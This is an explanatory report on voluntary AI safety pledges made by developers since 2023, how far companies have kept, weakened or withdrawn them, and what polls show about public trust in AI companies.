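# How broken voluntary AI safety pledges affect trust in developers and regulators

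## What counts as a broken AI safety pledge, and what does it mean to trust its maker?

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about future safety conduct that no law obliges its maker to keep. Since 2023, most of the large AI developers have made several, often at a government's invitation. They have promised to test their models before release, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in extreme cases, not build or release a model. Companies have since failed to meet some of these promises, weakened others and withdrawn others. There is little direct evidence on whether this reduces trust in the companies or in the governments that collected the promises. The question is also hard to state clearly, because journalists and pollsters use both "broken" and "trust" to mean several different things.

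### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a common list of commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues count eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research AI's risks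 to society and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

Whether a company has broken these promises depends partly on their exact wording. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could release a new model without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies also promised to act this way only until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the list as a "bridge to government action". Critics complained about vagueness from the start. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies already tested their models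 before release, and that the commitment on testing didn't specify what the tests would look like or who would run them. Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

In the same period, companies began publishing their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. These frameworks tend to be more specific than any commitments the White House obtained, but each company can rewrite its own.

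At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a joint promise from AI companies to write such frameworks. The UK government named the first sixteen signatories in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included all seven companies that had made the White House commitments in July 2023, as well as Cohere and IBM, which had joined those commitments that September. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Other companies signed later. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not bring the risks back below those thresholds, it would "not develop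 or deploy a model or system at all".

That is about as strong as a voluntary promise gets, but the signatories hedged it. They noted in the text, unofficially reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that their approaches might "evolve in the future", and promised to publicly explain any change and the reasons for it. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

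The United States returned to voluntary arrangements in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September he and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists people who came to the White House but did not sign, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier lists.

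The accord has four layers. A company sets up internal controls over what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. "Self-policing" slightly understates the role of the outside auditor, though the auditor reports to the company's own board. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (IANS) quotes the signatories' hope of giving the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the passages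 it quotes include no commitment to show the public an audit.

### Five things people call a broken pledge

Suppose an invented company promises to give outside experts thirty days with every new model before releasing it. A newspaper might report any of the following as a broken promise:

1. Missed: the company releases a model that no outside expert has seen.
2. Met only in letter: the experts get their thirty days, but with a version so restricted that they cannot run most of their tests.
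3. Silently revised: someone at the company changes "thirty days" to "an appropriate period" on its website, and nobody announces it.
4. Openly withdrawn: the company announces that it will no longer wait for outside experts, because its competitors do not wait for them.
5. Impossible to check from outside: the company declares that the experts had their thirty days, but names no expert and publishes no result.

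Here, a breach is conduct that falls short of what a pledge said, whether or not its maker admits it. Only the missed promise is plainly a breach, and real misses are seldom as clear as the invented one. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico story that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. This is a weaker charge than refusing access, and the companies could presumably have answered that they were still working on it.

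A company that meets only the literal terms of a promise has done what it said, but it can still disappoint people who had good reason to expect more. Vaguer wording leaves more room for this. A promise of "external testing" that doesn't specify who tests or for how long is very hard to break, because even a cursory test would satisfy it.

When a company silently revises its safety policy, its conduct may never contradict the version on its website, because the policy changed first. An outsider would need an old copy to notice the change. The Seoul signatories, however, also promised to explain changes publicly, so a signatory that quietly weakens its framework breaks that promise even if it follows the new version exactly.

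By the same reasoning, a signatory that openly withdraws a promise and gives its reasons has arguably done what the Seoul text allows. The text can be read two ways. The signatories reserved the right to change their *approaches*, and one could insist that the promise not to deploy a dangerous model is a commitment, not an approach. But they described those approaches as the ones detailed in the numbered paragraphs, which include the promise not to deploy. Someone who relied on the original promise may not care much which reading is right.

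A lack of public evidence that a developer kept a pledge does not prove that the developer broke it. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, they gave a zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence from the company itself. They acknowledge that, except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and that a company may have sound security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A zero can therefore mean that a company did not act or only that it did not disclose what it did, so the compliance rates may understate actual compliance. Outsiders also cannot judge whether a developer has kept a pledge when only the developer and the government have read its terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release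 the voluntary framework behind his June order, which the government had kept confidential.

### Trust and its three grounds

In this report, trust means willingness to depend on someone whose conduct you cannot control or fully check. This definition is based on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Vulnerability is the important part, because people can cooperate without trusting each other if nothing is at stake or if an outside power will punish any cheating.

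Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not people perceive them, so a company can be trusted more or less than it deserves. Mayer and colleagues reduced the many such qualities in earlier literature to three. They argued that people's trust depends on how much of each quality they perceive and on their general readiness to trust others.

Ability is skill in a particular domain. A developer may be excellent at training models but poor at protecting them from theft. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, and Mayer and colleagues count the match between words and actions among the main evidence for it. A broken pledge would seem to damage trust in a developer's integrity, although not always. If a company misses a deadline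 because its engineers could not build the safeguard in time, it raises doubt about its ability and perhaps nothing else.

Trust after a broken pledge depends heavily on which explanation people accept. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who makes a decision at odds with earlier ones. Employees doubt the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from above. A developer that drops a promise and points to its competitors is asking to be excused for a similar reason. But a manager under orders has little choice, while the developer's critics and defenders will disagree about whether competitive pressure left it any.

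There is some evidence that perceived ability, benevolence and integrity affect trust as the theory predicts. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) reports a fourteen-month field study in which employees came to trust top management more after their firm introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable. Changes in these three perceptions statistically accounted for the link. But those employees worked for the managers they were judging. Mayer and colleagues had built their model for one identifiable party trusting another inside an organisation, and warned that it might not apply in other settings.

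Applying this theory to the public and an AI company is a stretch. Benevolence in the theory involves an attachment to the particular person who trusts, and it is unclear what that would mean between a company and many millions of strangers. Under the theory, integrity should also matter most early in a relationship, before anyone has evidence of benevolence. Most people's relationship with an AI developer probably never gets past that stage. If so, kept and broken promises should matter more to the public than they would between colleagues, but this is an inference from the theory, not an empirical finding.

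### Who trusts, and how anyone could tell

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". With AI pledges, it also matters who is doing the trusting. Members of the public may have seen a headline, and they bear the consequences of an accident whether or not they have ever used the product. Customers mostly need the product to work and the company to look after their data. Employees can see much of what happens behind a pledge, and some took the job because of it. Investors have money at stake and may regard a costly safety promise as a liability. Lawmakers have to decide whether a promise makes a law unnecessary. Experts who follow the companies closely read successive versions of each framework and are the most likely to notice an unannounced revision. Since integrity means adherence to principles that the *observer* finds acceptable,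 an investor and a safety researcher could draw opposite conclusions about a company's character from the same withdrawn pledge.

Researchers studying whether trust has fallen have mostly had to look at one of four things, none of which can substitute for the others.

Polls record attitudes. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and pollsters usually don't specify what they would be trusting the companies to do. A respondent could trust a developer to supply a useful chatbot but not to hold back a dangerous model.

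Continued use of a product is behaviour, but it is weak evidence of trust. People will keep dealing with a company they distrust if they have no good alternative, and an employer may have chosen the software. Safety promises pose a further problem, because someone who fears that a model will help a stranger make a weapon does not reduce their own exposure by cancelling a subscription, so keeping it is no sign of trust.

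Reliance on a promise is much closer to what Mayer and colleagues describe. They distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk, from taking one. A lawmaker who shelves a bill on model testing because the companies have promised to test takes a risk, and so does a hospital that skips its own checks for the same reason. Both stand to lose if the promise fails. Reliance is also the hardest of the four to observe, because it consists largely of precautions that people did not take.

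Support for regulation, finally, is an opinion about whether anyone should have to depend on trust at all. Someone who thinks well of one developer may still want a law to restrain its less scrupulous rivals, while someone who distrusts developers and the government equally may want no law. Rising support for regulation is therefore consistent with falling trust in companies, but it does not show that trust has fallen.

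Even a clear drop in reliance on a company's word would not prove that people trust the company less. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust only if it outweighs the risk they perceive in the situation. That perceived risk may well grow as AI systems become more capable, so a customer or a lawmaker could stop relying on a company's word without thinking any worse of the company.

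## How often have AI companies failed to keep their safety pledges?

Nobody has calculated a reliable failure rate, and doing so would be hard because it would require a full list of pledges, agreement on what each one required, and knowledge of what happens inside the companies. Researchers have scored companies on what they publish, an advocacy organisation has graded them, and journalists have reconstructed individual cases from the accounts of people who were there. On this evidence, companies have usually done something that fits the wording of a pledge. Clear failures seem less common than minimal or undocumented compliance, but several companies have since rewritten their strongest promises, which were about when they would stop work.

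### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to count how often companies kept their pledges. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model and its testing). They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

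Two of the researchers scored each item separately and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is quite a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions. The researchers attributed much of it to the vague wording of the commitments, which left two careful readers unsure what a company had promised.

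Amazon's score for protecting its model weights shows how this worked. The commitment had three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people whose jobs require it. For Nova, Amazon's main family of models, the scorers gave one point because they found a public description of how Amazon secures model weights on its cloud service. They gave no points for the other two indicators because they found nothing about insider threats specific to Nova and nothing to indicate that Amazon restricts access to the staff who need it. Amazon therefore scored one out of three, or 33%.

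Amazon got a zero because two scorers found nothing in its public documents saying that it restricts which employees can download Nova's weights, though it would be surprising if any employee could. A company can also get a zero for describing its work too vaguely. Adobe got one for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it tests for, even though the scorers knew that it red-teams Firefly, its image generator.

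The scoring method can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. The average score for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content was 92%, far above the average for any other commitment, largely because many signatories make no audio or image models and received credit by default. Amazon, for example, got the point for watermarking audio because Nova produces no audio. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scoring rules gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

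With those caveats, the companies' mean score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in a longer version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

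The authors suspect that the gap exists because the commitments suited the first group's business better, so it would be wrong to read it as a difference in honesty. They point out that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models.

Companies scored worst on weight security, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero, according to the paper's headline figures. The paper's table of scores differs slightly. It shows Palantir with full marks on all three indicators, which would make the average 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Silence is easier to defend on weight security than on any other commitment. The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that wants people to report problems has good reason to advertise the reward, yet eight companies scored zero. All of these scores predate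 OpenAI's security incidents of 2026, which a later section covers.

A year after the first seven companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported similar findings without scoring the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. This arguably satisfied the commitment because it was so loosely worded.

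Transformer also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, a model's capacity to copy itself, which the White House text lists among the dangers companies should test for. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Wang and colleagues later gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for covering the listed risks.

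The two assessments don't always agree. Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with the company's models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened the programme in the second half of 2024, or the assessors may have expected different things of it.

### The July 2026 index

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They also sent every company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about,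 weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D-. The reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The reviewers judged conduct against absolute standards, so these grades do not measure how well companies keep their pledges. A company that made no pledges and did nothing about safety would get an F without having broken a pledge. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments.

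One finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near specified danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one that depends partly on its competitors (discussed in a separate section below). According to one reviewer, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments, and Meta had retreated from its own. A reviewer also judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

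In these cases, companies revised or withdrew their promises, which is different from reaching a threshold and carrying on regardless. The changes still matter a good deal to anyone who relied on the original promises. If every developer may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for the rest.

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the index, which its two-page summary describes as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Such a panel would probably grade plans for controlling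 superhuman AI harshly, and no company got better than a D+ in that area. But the finding on pauses depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one.

Mistral, which came last, objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with whatever safety controls they need. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company never responded to the survey. Mistral has a fair point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer that gives away the weights can hardly do. But the objection doesn't apply to the safety framework that Mistral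 promised in Seoul to publish.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed. The institute found that five of them had published a framework by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, had not. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no framework either, but they had never promised one.

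Two of the seven companies failed to keep the pledge, which is the closest figure to a breach rate in this record. Both failures are unusually clear because the pledge set a deadline for a document whose existence can be checked. However, the sample is small and covers fewer than half of the original sixteen signatories.

xAI is a less tidy case. It did publish a framework, but it is harder to say whether that framework delivers the central Seoul promise, to "not develop or deploy" a model that stays above the company's risk thresholds. The index's reviewers found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework. They did not find a procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release, or anyone with defined authority to take that decision, and they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI had returned the institute's survey for earlier editions but did not return this one,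 and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

xAI has at best met the letter of its pledge, because a threshold does little if crossing it obliges nobody to act.

### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run models, and teams inside an AI company compete for it. The pledge was unusual because it specified how much the company would commit to safety work.

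In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the safety team never received close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that its chips came from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. By the time the article appeared in May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

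Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. Most said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. But they all agreed about the shortfall, and Leike had given a similar account under his own name.

Exactly what OpenAI had promised is less certain. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or as little as 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have claimed in early 2024 that it was still on schedule, though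 probably few people who saw the announcement understood it that way. OpenAI lost that defence when it dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year promise.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", with much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. The passages that Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The company might have argued that safety research elsewhere in the organisation counted towards the 20%, but it would have needed to give a figure for that research to be convincing.

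According to the sources, OpenAI missed this pledge, and the pledge's vagueness affects only by how much. Kahn wrote that the episode called into question whether people should trust the company's other public commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of several safety researchers who left in the same months, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In the quoted remarks, he said this was because he doubted that its leaders would handle very advanced AI responsibly, and he did not mention the compute pledge.

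### Pledges that companies kept

There is also a fair amount of evidence that companies have kept some of their pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly, and Wang and colleagues credited both with sharing information with the government. Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, including the one for publishing safety evaluations. Amazon says it watermarks every image and video that Nova generates, and it has built a tool to detect the watermarks. Seven companies earned credit for joining a forum whose members share sensitive information about risks. All sixteen publicly describe what their models can do, although Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards them for that anyway.

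Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of the safeguards in its published safety framework into operation. The institute lists Meta's framework as similarly advanced, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. But it cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and acknowledges that it has to assume they are telling the truth.

Some kept promises are as hard to confirm as broken ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved. Outsiders can't check the claim, so whether they count the pledge as kept depends on whether they already trust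 the forum.

News coverage probably also makes the industry's record look worse than it is, because broken pledges get reported more than kept ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI's safety team was short of chips, but it would not have run a story if the chips had arrived. On the other hand, a company can keep a pledge without changing anything if it promised only what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part, partly so that outsiders can tell which actions the commitment caused.

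## Has public trust in AI companies fallen because of broken pledges?

Existing polls cannot show whether broken pledges have reduced public trust in AI companies. Most Americans and Britons think poorly of these companies, very few Australians say they trust them, and on some measures opinion got worse in 2025 and 2026. But the closest thing to a direct American measure of trust shows no overall change since 2024. None of the pollsters appears to have asked whether people had heard of a safety pledge, and people mostly give other reasons for their distrust.

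### Has trust fallen at all?

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times, and few pollsters have done this for trust in AI companies. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked US adults in 2024 and 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". According to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 38% of the 5,119 people surveyed between 17 and 23 February 2026 answered "not too much" and 21% answered "none", a total of 59%. The total was also 59% in August 2024, when the two figures were 39% and 20%. In both years, 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

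With samples of about 5,000, Pew could have missed a change of one or two percentage points, but it would have detected a collapse in trust. The question also covers more than AI developers, because US companies that "use" AI include banks and supermarkets.

The overall share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies stayed flat, but the parties diverged. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that over two years this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

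Each year, Gallup and Bentley University ask adults, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, when Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 adults. Gallup (2026) then reported a slight fall to 27%, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Although "businesses" is an even broader category than Pew's, trust on this measure rose by ten points over the same two years in which OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline.

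In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 US adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The article gives no earlier result for that question. It also reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. The margin of error is three points, so the rise since August may be chance.

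Respondents could also worry that companies have done too little without distrusting them. Several company leaders had said much the same thing that month, and a respondent might have agreed with those leaders because they seemed honest.

YouGov found in autumn 2026 that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* compares this with 50% for big technology companies, 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* describes tobacco and gambling companies, which did worst, as far more unpopular than AI companies.

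The 59% is hard to compare with an earlier YouGov poll, *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), which covered 5,697 adults in January 2025. That poll asked about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", which may have brought Google or Microsoft to mind more readily than OpenAI, so a difference between the two results could come from the wording. YouGov has also asked UK adults directly how their trust in AI changed over a year: 20% said it had risen, 24% said it had fallen, and half reported no change. This small net fall is based on people's memory of their own opinions, and it concerns trust in the technology rather than in the companies that make it.

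### Opinions of particular companies and their leaders

Figures for individual companies should be more useful, since particular companies broke or withdrew pledges. The best published series is from Australia, where the polling company Roy Morgan interviews between 1,500 and 2,000 people a month. It asks them, without showing a list, which brands they trust or distrust and why, and ranks the brands on a twelve-month average.

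OpenAI entered Australia's twenty most distrusted brands for the first time in the year to March 2026, when it fell seven places to 19th, according to Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; OpenAI enters the top 20* (2026). Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow* (2026) places it 16th by June. Distrust of the company has climbed steeply since late 2025, but trust in it has stayed flat and very low, so it is slightly misleading to say that Australians' trust in OpenAI has fallen.

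This series comes closest to showing a company losing public goodwill, and Roy Morgan also asked people for their reasons. They said OpenAI does not protect privacy, is unethical and is dishonest, and all three complaints became more common. Others mentioned greed and damage to the environment. "Dishonest" could well include a broken promise, but none of the three comments about OpenAI that Roy Morgan printed mentions one. The closest is a complaint that its chief executive "believes AI could end the world but runs the company anyway".

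Michele Levine, Roy Morgan's chief executive, said that distrust of OpenAI and of Palantir, a defence software company, had grown without "a definable and definitive scandal". She contrasted them with companies such as supermarkets accused of price gouging. Roy Morgan, which asked Australians for their reasons, links the rise in distrust of Optus, a telephone company, to an outage of the emergency number in September 2025 in which people died. It doesn't link the rise in distrust of OpenAI to broken pledges or any other event.

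American figures for individual companies mostly come from single polls. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on 2 to 4 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives the results as net ratings, meaning the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft averaged plus 20, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were all between minus 20 and minus 42. When asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%.

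Veleonis advises clients on public opinion, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI companies have a trust problem. Its press release also gives no earlier results, so readers can't tell from it whether these ratings have gone up or down.

Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI and Anthropic highest and Apple lowest on the White House commitments, yet voters liked Apple and disliked OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not prove that the public ignores broken pledges, because the comparison covers only a few companies and the compliance scores partly measure how much each one publishes. But voters apparently judge these companies on something other than compliance, most likely their experience of buying phones and software from some of them for decades.

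The executives did worse than their companies. In the co/efficient poll, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had a net rating of minus 3, Dario Amodei of Anthropic minus 33, Sam Altman of OpenAI minus 51 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta minus 66. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine people to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 75% did not trust Amodei, about 70% did not trust Altman and 65% did not trust Nadella. Amodei did better than Altman in the first poll and slightly worse in the second. The samples and questions differed, but respondents don't seem to have been carefully comparing safety records.

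One set of polls, by Public Policy Polling for the Tech Oversight Project, has measured the executives' popularity more than once. Alberto's newsletter compilation, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, cites the results. In June 2025, among 541 registered voters, net favourability was minus 16 for Altman, minus 41 for Zuckerberg and minus 22 for Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In a later round, it was minus 36, minus 59 and minus 45. Bezos's rating fell by 23 points and Altman's by 20, although Altman, not Bezos, runs an AI developer with a well-publicised broken pledge. A cause common to rich technology executives fits this better than anything OpenAI did about safety.

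### Did people know about the pledges?

A broken pledge can only reduce someone's trust directly if they have heard about it. Pew's published questions for February 2026 cover chatbots, doorbells, thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, privacy and regulation, but not safety pledges. The published results of the other polls don't measure awareness of the pledges either. Some of the questions are also too general to detect a reaction to a broken pledge. In YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), Americans rated "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so someone who had lost trust in one of them might give the same answer as before.

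Reuters and Ipsos came closest to asking about awareness. In their September poll, 69% said they had been following coverage of the big AI developers' appeals for slower progress and closer oversight. If they reported this accurately, it suggests that a large story about AI safety can reach most of the public. But that story was about companies asking for restraint rather than abandoning it, and it received far more coverage than a revision to a policy document normally would.

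Awareness of the pledges is probably much lower. Only 6% of Americans in Pew's survey said they used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and probably few of the rest could describe the company's safety framework. People can hardly resent a broken promise they didn't know about, even though they can distrust a company they don't know well. Roy Morgan cautions that distrust "doesn't require familiarity", since most Australians had not heard of Palantir a year before it reached 30th place.

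Low awareness also limits what a flat trend can prove. If 5% of adults heard about a broken pledge, and the share of them with confidence in AI companies fell by 20 points, the national figure would fall by only one point (5% of 20), too little for Pew to detect. Pew's unchanged 59% is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the whole public, but almost no evidence of how the people who were paying attention reacted.

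Broken pledges may also reduce trust indirectly. A few journalists, researchers and former employees notice that a company has weakened its policy, and their general opinion of the company reaches people who never learn the details. Someone who tells Roy Morgan that OpenAI is dishonest might have been influenced in this way. A poll that asked only about awareness of specific pledges would miss this effect.

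### Other things that could have reduced trust

Several other developments reached far more people than any pledge did, and most of them became more prominent over the same period.

Fear for jobs is perhaps the most obvious cause of distrust other than broken pledges. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, describes a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades and 5% expected more. In the CNBC poll, 45% of young adults thought AI would harm their careers and 10% thought it would help. Bentley University found that 79% of Americans under 30 do not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, more than in any other age group. Marco Marabelli, a professor there, attributes this to their fear of being replaced and concern about the climate, and does not mention promises.

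Most Americans now oppose having AI data centres built near them. According to Alberto's compilation, the pollster Change Research found that Americans supported local construction by 51% to 26% in March 2025 and opposed it by 65% to about 25% in April 2026. Few of the other measures changed nearly as much. People who blame an AI company for their electricity bill may well give it a low trust rating, whatever they think of its safety work.

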